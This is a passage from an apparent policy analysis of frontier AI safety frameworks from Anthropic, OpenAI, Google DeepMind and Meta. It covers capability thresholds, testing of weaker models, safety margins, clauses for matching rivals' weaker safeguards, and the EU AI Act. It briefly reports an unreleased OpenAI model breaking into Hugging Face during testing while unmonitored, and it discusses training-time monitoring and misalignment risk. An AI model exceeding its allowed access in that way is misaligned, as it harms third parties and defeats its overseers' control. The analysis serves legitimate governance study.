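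Anthropic's fourth threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting consequences. Because the threshold depends on how staff use a model as well as what the model can do, a weaker model could meet it by doing a lot of trusted work inside the company.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but the company's policy has no threshold for hacking. Version 3.1 of the policy was in force at the time, and Anthropic has recorded no removal of a hacking threshold since then. The best-known decision to withhold a model in 2026 therefore seems to have been based on an ability outside the company's own list of thresholds. A company can set hacking safeguards without a formal threshold, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 5, but outsiders then can't check the decision against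 a published threshold.

OpenAI doesn't deploy a model at its High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At its Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level for hacking. Withholding such a model from the public does not satisfy the framework, because the model's behaviour inside the company may also be dangerous.

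### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the scenarios that could cause them. Meta then asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of those scenarios. If it would, and Meta can't reduce the risk, Meta rates the risk as critical and stops development. If the model would significantly help but not enable the whole scenario, Meta rates the risk as high and doesn't release the model. Meta can release models with lower ratings.

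How the uniqueness test works depends on what the model is compared with. If the model is compared only with textbooks, search engines and ordinary software, the test is an absolute threshold with a pre-AI baseline. If it is also compared with other AI models, the test works like the availability rule, and only the first model to reach an ability can fail it.

Suppose a company underestimated a model before releasing it, and the model can take an attacker through every step of a scenario. The company's next model is faster and more reliable at the same steps. On a literal reading of "uniquely enables" that includes other AI models in the comparison, the new model doesn't uniquely enable the scenario, because the old one enables it too. The company's earlier mistake would then count in favour of its next release. Comparing the models with non-AI tools would avoid this and also show that the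 older model needs attention.

The word "uniquely" also makes the standard hard to meet. A model that cuts the cost of an attack from $1 million to $10,000 may put the attack within reach of a hundred times as many people, but someone with $1 million could have carried it out without the model. Meta's high rating covers some of these cases because it requires only significant help.

### How fixed the thresholds are

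A company can still revise a threshold that doesn't depend on rival models. Anthropic originally set a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024 it turned this threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing, after concluding that the levels it first considered didn't warrant stronger safeguards. It revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for automated research in July.

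OpenAI announced a larger revision of its safety framework in August. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company concluded the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. OpenAI made the announcement just as Astra appeared to be approaching the Critical threshold.

Some of these changes were probably improvements. A threshold written before anyone had seen a capable model is likely to be badly worded, and OpenAI later judged that Astra had crossed the existing one. But a company learns most about a threshold's flaws when a model is about to reach it, which is also when the company gains most from relaxing it. Publishing a record of the changes, as Anthropic does, at least lets outsiders see whether the threshold was tightened or relaxed.

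### Which models a company tests

The thresholds are mostly absolute, but the rules on which models to test are often comparative. Google DeepMind applies its framework to frontier models, which it defines as those whose general abilities come near or exceed those of other Google models. The procedure has several steps:

- Before the first public release of a new frontier model, Google DeepMind runs a full assessment of its dangerous capabilities.
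- When it produces a later version from the same main training run, it compares that version's general benchmark results and other characteristics with those of the last version it fully assessed.
- It may also run shorter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities.
- It repeats the full assessment if the new version is meaningfully more capable and the increase could undermine the case for accepting its risks.

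Google DeepMind writes that it "may" make the same comparison for models below the frontier to decide whether they need a full assessment. It can also skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, along with agents that substantially advance the frontier. It also covers minor updates and smaller models distilled from larger ones if they prove unexpectedly capable. Changing how people can use an existing model, for instance by publishing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it, can also bring it back under review.

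Anthropic's framework covers more of its weaker models. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already reported on. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It can leave a weaker new model until the next Risk Report, though it also publishes system cards with its releases.

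Testing only the strongest model is efficient as long as that model is safely below the threshold. If a company's best model scores 45 on the invented scale and the threshold is 60, there is little reason to test its weaker models. Once the best model scores 90, the company can't tell from that score whether its other models score 55 or 65. Companies first wrote their frameworks when their best models were below most thresholds. By late 2026, some of the best models had crossed them, so the weaker models needed their own tests.

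The reasoning also assumes that a model with lower general ability is weaker at everything, but Opus 5.5, from a lower tier than Mythos 5.1, was at least as good at hacking. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so a pair like them would count as two versions of one model under Google DeepMind's definitions. General benchmarks might not show how much hacking ability had grown between the versions. The shorter tests for dangerous capabilities might show it, if the company chose to run them.

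OpenAI's experience shows the danger of deciding in advance which models matter. During testing, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI then required a new kind of monitoring during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for every model at least as capable as one called Sol. The monitoring checks every token and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds roughly 20% to the computation required, which is a strong incentive not to apply it to every model. Using a named model as the minimum has a clear advantage over using the frontier, because models at Sol's level will still qualify for monitoring if OpenAI builds something far better.

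The company's other recent rules also focus on new and unreleased models. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed writing structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with full safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough) as a long-term aim. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. OpenAI contains a model in a sealed environment during research, tests its alignment and watches its behaviour during staff use, and adds protection against large-scale misuse on release. These measures address much of the danger from the most capable models, but an older model on sale is already past the first two stages.

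### Anthropic's fourfold trigger and its replacement

Anthropic used to have a more mechanical rule for when to test its models, based on growth in effective compute. Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling both is a fourfold increase.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a new comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold rise in effective compute since the last one or six months of accumulated improvements in post-training methods. Under the six-month rule, better fine-tuning and scaffolding could prompt an assessment even if the company had not trained a larger model. The interval had previously been three months, but Anthropic found that this pushed teams to test frequently instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods.

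The two triggers would often have come close together. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, a fourfold rise would take about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would be reached first.

The original 2023 policy also included a sixfold safety buffer. Let K be the effective compute at which a model would cross a threshold. Anthropic aimed to design tests that would raise the alarm at K/6, well before the danger point. A model just below K/6 would pass, and could then grow fourfold before its next test:

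4 × K/6 = 2K/3

That is still below K, with a factor of 1.5 to spare for errors and unexpected improvements.

For a released model that other people can enhance, the sixfold buffer would have covered modest enhancements but not the largest ones. Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance by as much as increasing training computation more than fivefold, and many by as much as increasing it more than 20-fold. A fivefold gain would take a model from just under K/6 to just under 5K/6, which is still within the buffer. A 20-fold gain would take it to about 3.3K. Such gains are often narrow, so an enhanced model might exceed the threshold on some tasks and not others.

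Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024, along with a rule that testers should spend about 1% of the training computation on elicitation. It thought fixed methods would become outdated and the science of testing was too immature to specify how large a buffer should be. Instead, it required testers to match the effort it expected from attackers and to estimate informally how further research would raise a model's performance. This approach was more flexible and could in principle require more than the sixfold buffer did, but it made it harder for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic's safety margin was large enough.

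Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced this arrangement in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards. Anthropic now separates its own plans from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, and doesn't promise to follow those measures alone, partly because rivals might not follow them.

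Regularly scheduled Risk Reports replaced the fourfold trigger. Anthropic must now cover every model on public sale, including weaker ones, in a report at least every six months, even if its models have barely improved. For each model or group of similar models, it must set out the test results, safeguards and remaining risk. However, the current policy does not require Anthropic to rerun its tests on older models, and it sets no allowance for what users might add to them. Anthropic could therefore comply by citing old results and explaining why they still apply.

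The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 report concentrates on Mythos 5 and Model 2, the stronger model that only staff used. According to the contents list, the section on all Anthropic's other models begins on page 75 and the next section begins on page 76. Such brief coverage may be enough for misalignment, where the greatest danger comes from the most capable models with the most access. It would be a poor way to assess misuse, because customers have far more access to the weaker models.

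### Safety margins and precautionary ratings

A company can allow for uncertainty by treating a model as over the threshold before tests show that it is. If C is the model's measured capability, T the threshold and m a safety margin, the rule becomes

C + m ≥ T

The margin has to cover both test errors and any capability users may add after release. With T at 60 and a margin of 10, a model scoring 52 gets the stronger safeguards and one scoring 48 doesn't. If users later improve the 48-point model by 15 points, it reaches 63, so the margin was too small. The company will find this out only if it tests the model again.

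Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds slightly below its main ones, to give warning that a model may cross a main threshold before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company investigates how close it is to the main one and prepares a response, usually involving stronger safeguards. If it decides that the model is still far from dangerous, it may move the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable when the original alert was too sensitive, but unless the company has good evidence that the danger is still distant, the margin between the alert and main thresholds can shrink each time a model reaches an alert.

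Google DeepMind says that when it elicits a model's capabilities, it seeks to apply suitable scaffolding, computation and other enhancements so that it tests "systems that will likely be produced with the model". This is the right target for a released model, but the wording does not specify how far ahead testers must look. The scaffolds likely to exist within a month may be much weaker than those likely within two years, when customers may still be using the model.

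Google makes an exception for its AI research thresholds, which it may judge partly by its own staff's progress, because it doesn't expect outsiders to put significantly more effort than Google into speeding up AI research. That assumption is plausible for a large AI company, but it would be much less plausible for biology or hacking, where a government or criminal group may put more effort into a model than its developer did.

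OpenAI aims to approximate the most that a capable attacker could get out of a model. Its testers use a version that rarely refuses and the best scaffolds available at the time, and they should add fine-tuning if the company plans to release the weights. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss used this approach. Because testers can only use existing scaffolds, the approach still needs a margin for ones built later.

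A company can also handle uncertainty by changing what it has to prove. Since October 2024, Anthropic had needed a positive argument that a model was far enough below a threshold, instead of waiting for a preset test to show that the model had crossed it. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make that argument about Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons, though it hadn't established that the model was over the threshold. As a precaution, it applied its stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, adding filters for dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's weights. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released on the same day, kept the ordinary safeguards because Anthropic could still rule out the danger.

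This approach protects against overconfidence, but it works less well as tests become too easy. If a large and a small model both pass nearly every question, the company can't use the results to show that the small one is below the threshold. It then has to find harder tests, treat both models as dangerous, or rely more on judgement. Anthropic faced a version of this problem with its automated research tests in August 2026. The precautionary choice is to put strong safeguards on both models, which inconveniences honest users more as more models are affected.

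### Retesting a model already on sale

The frameworks are clearer about changes a developer makes to a released model than about scaffolds and tools that other people build around it.

Google DeepMind's rule for repeating a full assessment applies to new versions that the company produces, so it doesn't require another one when an outsider builds a powerful scaffold around an existing version. The company monitors models after release and may update its risk assessment and safeguards based on what it learns. An attack that used the scaffold would presumably prompt such an update, but some harm would already have happened by then.

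OpenAI has an additional review schedule because of European law. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company considers at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. These commitments are in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which, unlike the Preparedness Framework, depends on legal limits for training computation. Including integrations is useful because a model's surroundings can make it more dangerous. But the six-monthly review is for the most capable models, so it may not cover an older or smaller one that people have since improved.

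Anthropic's regular reports cover every public model, so the company can periodically consider improvements developed elsewhere. But neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind lists a new outside scaffold or fine-tuning method as a reason to retest immediately. A company could add such a trigger by testing each promising new method on one or two of its weaker models, then retesting the whole range if scores rose by more than a set amount.

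The best harness in Qian and colleagues' study nearly doubled a small model's score without any retraining. A similar jump on a hacking test could take a model from well below a threshold to well above it within days, and a company that reviews its models every six months could miss the change for almost that long.

Retesting a released model is most useful when the developer can act on the result by adding filters or switching the model off. A developer can do neither once others have downloaded the weights, so open-weight models need a larger safety margin in the assessment before release.

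### How companies have rated their weaker models

Companies have assessed the models below under these rules. Each was smaller or weaker than the best model its developer had at the time, and the developers released them to the public with quite different safeguards.

| Model | Released | Developer's assessment | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | April 2025 | Below High in biology, hacking and AI research | Refusal training and a monitor for biological requests |
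| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Below the threshold that Anthropic couldn't rule out for Opus 4 | Ordinary safeguards, not ASL-3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Below High in biology and hacking, even after worst-case fine-tuning | Refusal training and filtered training data, with no control after download |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | Below the threshold for ASL-3 | Ordinary safeguards, although the larger Sonnet 4.5 had ASL-3 |
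| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2026 | Much weaker than Mythos 5 at hacking | Hacking safeguards like those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Over the threshold for existing biological and chemical weapons, but not for new ones | Broad biological safeguards built for the strongest public models |

Both companies assessed these models separately instead of assuming that anything below the frontier was safe. Anthropic also put strong safeguards on Opus 5.5 even though more capable Claude models existed. An absolute threshold should lead to safeguards like these, which a strict frontier rule might not have required.

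The gpt-oss assessment is the only one in the table that used a published attempt to fine-tune the model for harm. Similar worst-case tests on a few cheap hosted models would show how far users can reduce the safety margin through scaffolding and fine-tuning.

Anthropic based its decisions about Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 partly on comparisons with its other models. This saves work and treats similar models alike. But if the assessment of the reference model is wrong, the error carries over to every model compared with it.

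A rating can also become outdated. The later laboratory trial in which o4-mini wrote a robot's instructions for assembling DNA is a reason to test the model again with newer tools, though it doesn't show that OpenAI's rating was wrong. Only retesting would show whether the original margin was large enough.

### Outside assessments of the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%.

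Companies generally failed to state a numerical limit on acceptable risk or the capability thresholds at which they would pause development. Without a risk limit, a company assessing a weaker model has no clear way to decide whether its allowance for later scaffolding and fine-tuning should be 5 points or 25.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both revised their frameworks since those ratings. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the stronger protection of model weights against theft and the new lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harm, which might catch some weaker models that the main thresholds miss. The review still found that the framework depended on the company's internal judgement, with little external accountability.

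Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy ultimately decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company must seek outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model over the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information. A trust that helps oversee the company can request a review in other cases. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgements about the models were right.

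## Clauses that allow weaker safeguards when a rival has released a similar model

Several safety frameworks allow a company to relax the safeguards tied to a capability threshold, without changing the threshold itself, when another developer reaches the same threshold with weaker protection. In an October 2025 brief for GovAI, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks compared their own risks with those of competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly.

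### How the clauses developed

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency". The company might loosen its restrictions if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help stop it. Anthropic would do this only in consultation with government authorities.

Anthropic adopted a much broader clause in October 2024. It said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent measures and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The rival no longer had to be malicious, and its model didn't have to exist yet. Anthropic also dropped its promise to consult governments first, and instead said it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest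 significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The Frontier Model Forum says Anthropic also promised to keep more conservative safeguards than the other developer, but that promise isn't in the clause as Williams and colleagues quote it.

Google DeepMind's first framework, published in 2024, had no clause tying its safeguards to competitors' models. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones, which could have excused almost any departure from them. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision on protecting model weights from theft. This provision lets the company lower its security level for a model that is not meaningfully different in capability from publicly available models with weaker security.

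This is easy to defend when the other model is open-weight, because a thief gains little by stealing a model similar to one anyone can download. But the September version also dropped a condition. The February version, which the Frontier Model Forum quotes, referred to widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Without that condition, a model that had already helped someone do serious harm could count as a reason for lower security.

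In April 2025, OpenAI added a section on marginal risk. It allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards in a risk area if another developer develops or releases a model at OpenAI's High or Critical level in that area without comparable safeguards. A rival's weak safeguards on biology would therefore not justify weaker safeguards against hacking. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

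Microsoft and Amazon, which published their frameworks in February 2025, compare a model with available tools earlier, when deciding whether it has reached a threshold. OpenAI would have to conclude that its model was over the threshold before relaxing the safeguards. Microsoft could conclude that the same model was not over the threshold because a similar one was free to download, so it would not need to relax any safeguards. Meta's test of whether a model "uniquely enables" a catastrophe could work the same way.

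### Anthropic's 2026 policy

Anthropic removed its clause when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It had little need for the clause by then, because it no longer promised to follow its strictest recommendations if other companies did not. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic plans to keep its protections for models that could help people make existing chemical or biological weapons at least as strong as they are, whatever other companies do. But for more dangerous abilities, it plans to do less than it recommends for the whole industry.

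The comparison with rivals has become part of the procedure for approving a Risk Report. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on marginal grounds, the report must cover four matters:

- how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how the comparison affected the risk assessment;
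- what benefits come from keeping the existing models or building better ones;
- what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Anthropic also commits to saying when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from models others have already released.

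An appendix contains commitments that work in the opposite direction, requiring more of Anthropic when rivals have good safeguards. They mostly concern models over the threshold for automated AI research. If every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection and delay its own work until it can. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone, it will make such a case itself before continuing. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay its work to do so.

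One careless company with a sufficiently capable model is enough to release Anthropic from the first of these commitments, much as one could have triggered the old clause.

These commitments may soon matter in practice. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met the automated research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged that Mythos 5.2 itself did not meet the threshold. Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it meant or when it expects them, so an outsider can't tell whether the commitments already apply.

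OpenAI's clause is part of a framework that the company said in August 2026 it would rewrite. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training safeguards.

### Whether a company has used its clause

The two 2025 surveys, by GovAI and the Frontier Model Forum, describe what the clauses permit but give no example of a company using one. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that a related situation, in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue without strong protection, "has not yet arisen".

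The public release of GLM-5.3's weights came close to testing these clauses in practice. A company with a similar hosted model could have argued that its own filters against hacking now achieved little. Anthropic instead extended strong safeguards to its cheaper models in September and paused new general releases in November.

Outsiders should easily notice if OpenAI uses its clause, because the company has to announce it. A comparison made at the threshold stage, as in Microsoft's framework, could also lead to weaker safeguards, but without any announcement.

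### The companies' reasoning and OpenAI's conditions

Anthropic justified its 2024 clause by claiming that the company would add little to the risk once another developer had passed the threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI argues that such a release raises the baseline risk and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Both describe the fall in a safeguard's value shown in the earlier worked example. Williams and colleagues add that safeguards take time and money and that a company may fear falling behind rivals that do without them, a motive none of the frameworks states.

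OpenAI's conditions require it to rigorously confirm that the rival's model has the capability and lacks comparable safeguards. It must also judge that an adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it does prevent one kind. Two companies can't keep undercutting each other if each must stay safer than the other. But the condition sets the minimum just above the weakest rival's safeguards, however weak those are. When the rival's model is open-weight, almost any working filter is more protective, so the condition rules out very little. Whether OpenAI can weaken its safeguards then depends almost entirely on its own judgement about overall risk.

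The published clause also doesn't specify when OpenAI must restore its safeguards if, for example, the rival repairs its filters a month later or withdraws the model.

### What a company has to establish

Williams and colleagues divide the decision into three steps, and none of the frameworks they reviewed explained how the company would carry them out.

The company must first show that the rival's model is over the threshold. If it overestimates the model, it will relax its safeguards without good reason. It may have little evidence beyond the rival's announcements, which may be exaggerated, and test results that aren't comparable with its own. Results can also differ between tests. GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Mythos Preview on CyberGym but failed most of Irregular's multi-stage attacks. A company could cite either result, depending on whether it wanted to count the two models as equals.

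The next step is to show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep many details of their safeguards secret, and some measures leave little trace in a model's answers. For instance, a rival might have removed dangerous material from the training data, and an outsider could miss this or mistake it for an ordinary gap in the model's knowledge. Different techniques may also provide equally good protection. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably judge each other's safeguards when they lack rigorous ways of judging their own. Anthropic was slow to notice that its biological filters were off for outside contractors, and a competitor would have been even less likely to know.

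Finally, the company must show that relaxing its own safeguards adds no meaningful risk. OpenAI's clause doesn't define "meaningful", so the company has to decide what counts. It also has to know how attackers would behave, since they may never have heard of the rival's model or may find it awkward to use. Suppose 1,000 people want help with an attack, and only 300 of them know of an obscure model that will provide it. If a famous chatbot with the same ability drops its filters, the other 700 may get help from a service they already use. Relaxing safeguards can also add risk because attackers can combine models, and because harm from accidents or loss of control grows as more people use poorly protected models.

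Errors at the three steps compound. If a company gets each step right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only about half the time:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

A company also needs only one qualifying rival. If it examines ten, and has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that any given one is dangerous and poorly protected, the chance of at least one false trigger is

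1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

The errors probably tend in one direction. Williams and colleagues expect companies to overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors', and commercial pressure makes both mistakes more tempting.

### One defector and three followers

Even with perfect assessments, safeguards could erode suddenly if one developer weakened its own and many others followed almost at once. This would take only one release, rather than the series needed for the gradual ratchet described earlier, because the same release can trigger every company's clause.

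Suppose four companies, A, B, C and D, have equally capable models over the same threshold. Each receives 1,000 dangerous requests a month, and its filters stop 95% of them, so 50 get through. Then D, short of money, switches to cheaper filters that stop only half. A, B and C each invoke a clause like OpenAI's and switch to filters that stop 60%, which is still more protective than D's.

| Dangerous requests answered per month | Company D | A, B and C together | Total |
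|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| After D weakens its filters | 500 | 150 | 650 |
| After the others follow | 500 | 1,200 | 1,700 |

D's decision adds 450 answered requests. The other three companies' responses add 350 each, or 1,050 in total, so most of the damage comes from companies that followed their published rules. If each of the three considers anything under 400 too small to be meaningful, they can all truthfully report that they met the condition. If D then restores its old filters after a public outcry, the total falls only to 1,250 unless the others also reverse their decisions.

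The table assumes that attackers stay with the company they were already using. If they all moved to D when it weakened its filters, D would answer 2,000 requests a month. The companies' reasoning would then be correct, because nothing A, B and C did would make a difference as long as their filters remained stronger than D's. If half of the attackers at A, B and C moved, the three companies' responses would add 525 answered requests instead of 1,050. The case for the clauses depends heavily on how readily attackers switch, which a company would have to find out before relaxing its safeguards.

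### Transport, virus research and asbestos

The European transport rule mentioned earlier, that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, is called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". It also compares a system with others, but a careless operator can't lower the standard. If well-run tram lines have one serious accident per million journeys and a neglected line has five, a new line has to match the well-run ones. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the new line's operator could ask for permission to have four. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator that it needs fewer safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers.

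The comparison is a weaker objection to the clauses than it seems, because attackers can switch companies. Every unsafe airline adds to the total number of deaths, but an attacker turned away by one AI company may go to another, in which case the first company's filter has prevented nothing. The transport rule suits accidents that harm a company's own users, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot. It applies to misuse only to the extent that attackers don't switch.

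Research on dangerous viruses is a closer parallel. When several laboratories already work with a virus, people may think that one more laboratory adds fairly little risk, but they would object more to work on a new pathogen. However, outside bodies strictly supervise those laboratories, while AI companies would be applying the argument to themselves.

Courts have also dealt with the defence that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause cancer. Each mine owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at its mine, but some jurisdictions hold every owner liable regardless. An AI company could be in a worse position if it had identified a risk, installed safeguards and then removed them because a competitor had none. It could hardly claim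 that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Arguments for keeping such clauses

The main argument for these clauses is that burdensome safeguards can do harm when they don't reduce total risk, because they weaken the companies that care most about safety. Anthropic writes in its current policy that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protection, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier, and would presumably lose some customers to less careful ones.

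This argument is strongest for a long pause, which could make a company lose its place at the frontier. It is weaker for a filter. Fable 5's filters interrupted few sessions, so most customers had little reason to leave. OpenAI's new training monitoring is more burdensome than a filter, but much less so than a pause. Williams and colleagues also point out that strong safeguards can help a company commercially, by attracting cautious customers and staff and preparing it for later regulation. Nearly every company is also likely to regard itself as one of the careful ones, so nearly any company could make this argument.

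Another defence is that an openly stated exception is better than a promise that the company will quietly break. GovAI took this view of Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. Companies do fall short of strict commitments. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one set of tests three days late, had left some basic elicitation techniques out of others, and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the required sixfold buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and disclosed them, but another company might have kept them secret.

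Publishing a clause also lets outsiders criticise it before anyone uses it, as happened with OpenAI's. But readers don't always notice such clauses. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones, yet people easily got the impression that the policy was binding.

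GovAI supported the rewrite but worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. The frameworks themselves could then erode suddenly because a careful company had been candid.

The clauses might even discourage companies from weakening their safeguards first. A shop that promises to match any competitor's price gives competitors less reason to cut theirs, since they would gain few customers. Similarly, D has less to gain from cheap filters if A, B and C will immediately save the same money. But this would deter only a company that weighs its rivals' responses, not a developer that releases open weights for reasons of its own. The first company to weaken its filters might also attract less blame if everyone else soon did the same.

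### Proposed repairs

A fixed baseline would stop companies from using each other's lapses to justify weakening their own safeguards. In the four-company case, suppose the companies had agreed that the total must never exceed 700 answered requests a month, compared with 200 at the start. D's decision raises the total to 650, and if any other company followed, it would break the limit. The careful companies would have to keep their strong filters while D saved money, which is the unfairness the clauses were meant to avoid. This is why the Frontier Model Forum doubts that developers could sustain a fixed standard without industry-wide rules or an international agreement.

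The Forum suggests, as a compromise, that each developer commit to safety standards as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information about its safeguards for others to do the same. This resembles the transport rule if the baseline means good current practice, and OpenAI's clause if it means the practice of the company with the weakest safeguards. Even good current practice would decline once most companies had relaxed their safeguards, so the Forum's version would still need a fixed minimum.

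Better information would help with the first two steps of GovAI's analysis. Williams and colleagues note that companies have sometimes collaborated on evaluations, which could help compare their models. Rivals have reasons to withhold some information from each other, but an independent reviewer could examine both companies' information in confidence.

METR has tried something similar with one company, Anthropic, which shared a private version of its August report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could redact non-public information from the published review, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought the models might plausibly have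 already crossed the automated research threshold, while Anthropic had judged that they hadn't.

According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private report's figures that AI progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the doubling that defines the threshold, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. A competitor relying on the public report could easily have misjudged how close Anthropic was to the threshold. Because of confidentiality, METR also could not publish some of the forecasts that would let readers check the conclusion.

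A reviewer comparing two companies would need this kind of access to both, and a careless rival is the least likely to grant it. Publishing the findings also wouldn't oblige anyone to act on them. Anthropic's policy suggests that third parties go further and decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the argument is good enough. Auditors and standards bodies could start doing this voluntarily, but a company that wanted weaker safeguards could decline to take part unless a government required it to.

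## How laws and proposed common limits draw the line

Most AI laws cover models based on how much computation was used to train them. Developers can estimate that amount in advance, and officials don't have to agree on which abilities are dangerous. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) objected that such laws assume capability comes from scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers were already turning to other methods. The objection matters most for weaker models, because fine-tuning or scaffolding can improve them with little or no further training computation.

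### The AI Act's two tests

The European Union's AI Act has its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which *Recital 111* defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act therefore applies the frontier rule with a margin of about zero.

The Act also has a test easier to apply. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to the guide *Article 52 procedure*, a provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, but has to give detailed reasons. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can consider the number of users, how autonomously the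 model works and which tools it has.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The Act requires the Commission to update the computation threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note in February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the criteria for designating models. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the 10^25 threshold and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The official text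 consolidated on 27 July still has the original number.

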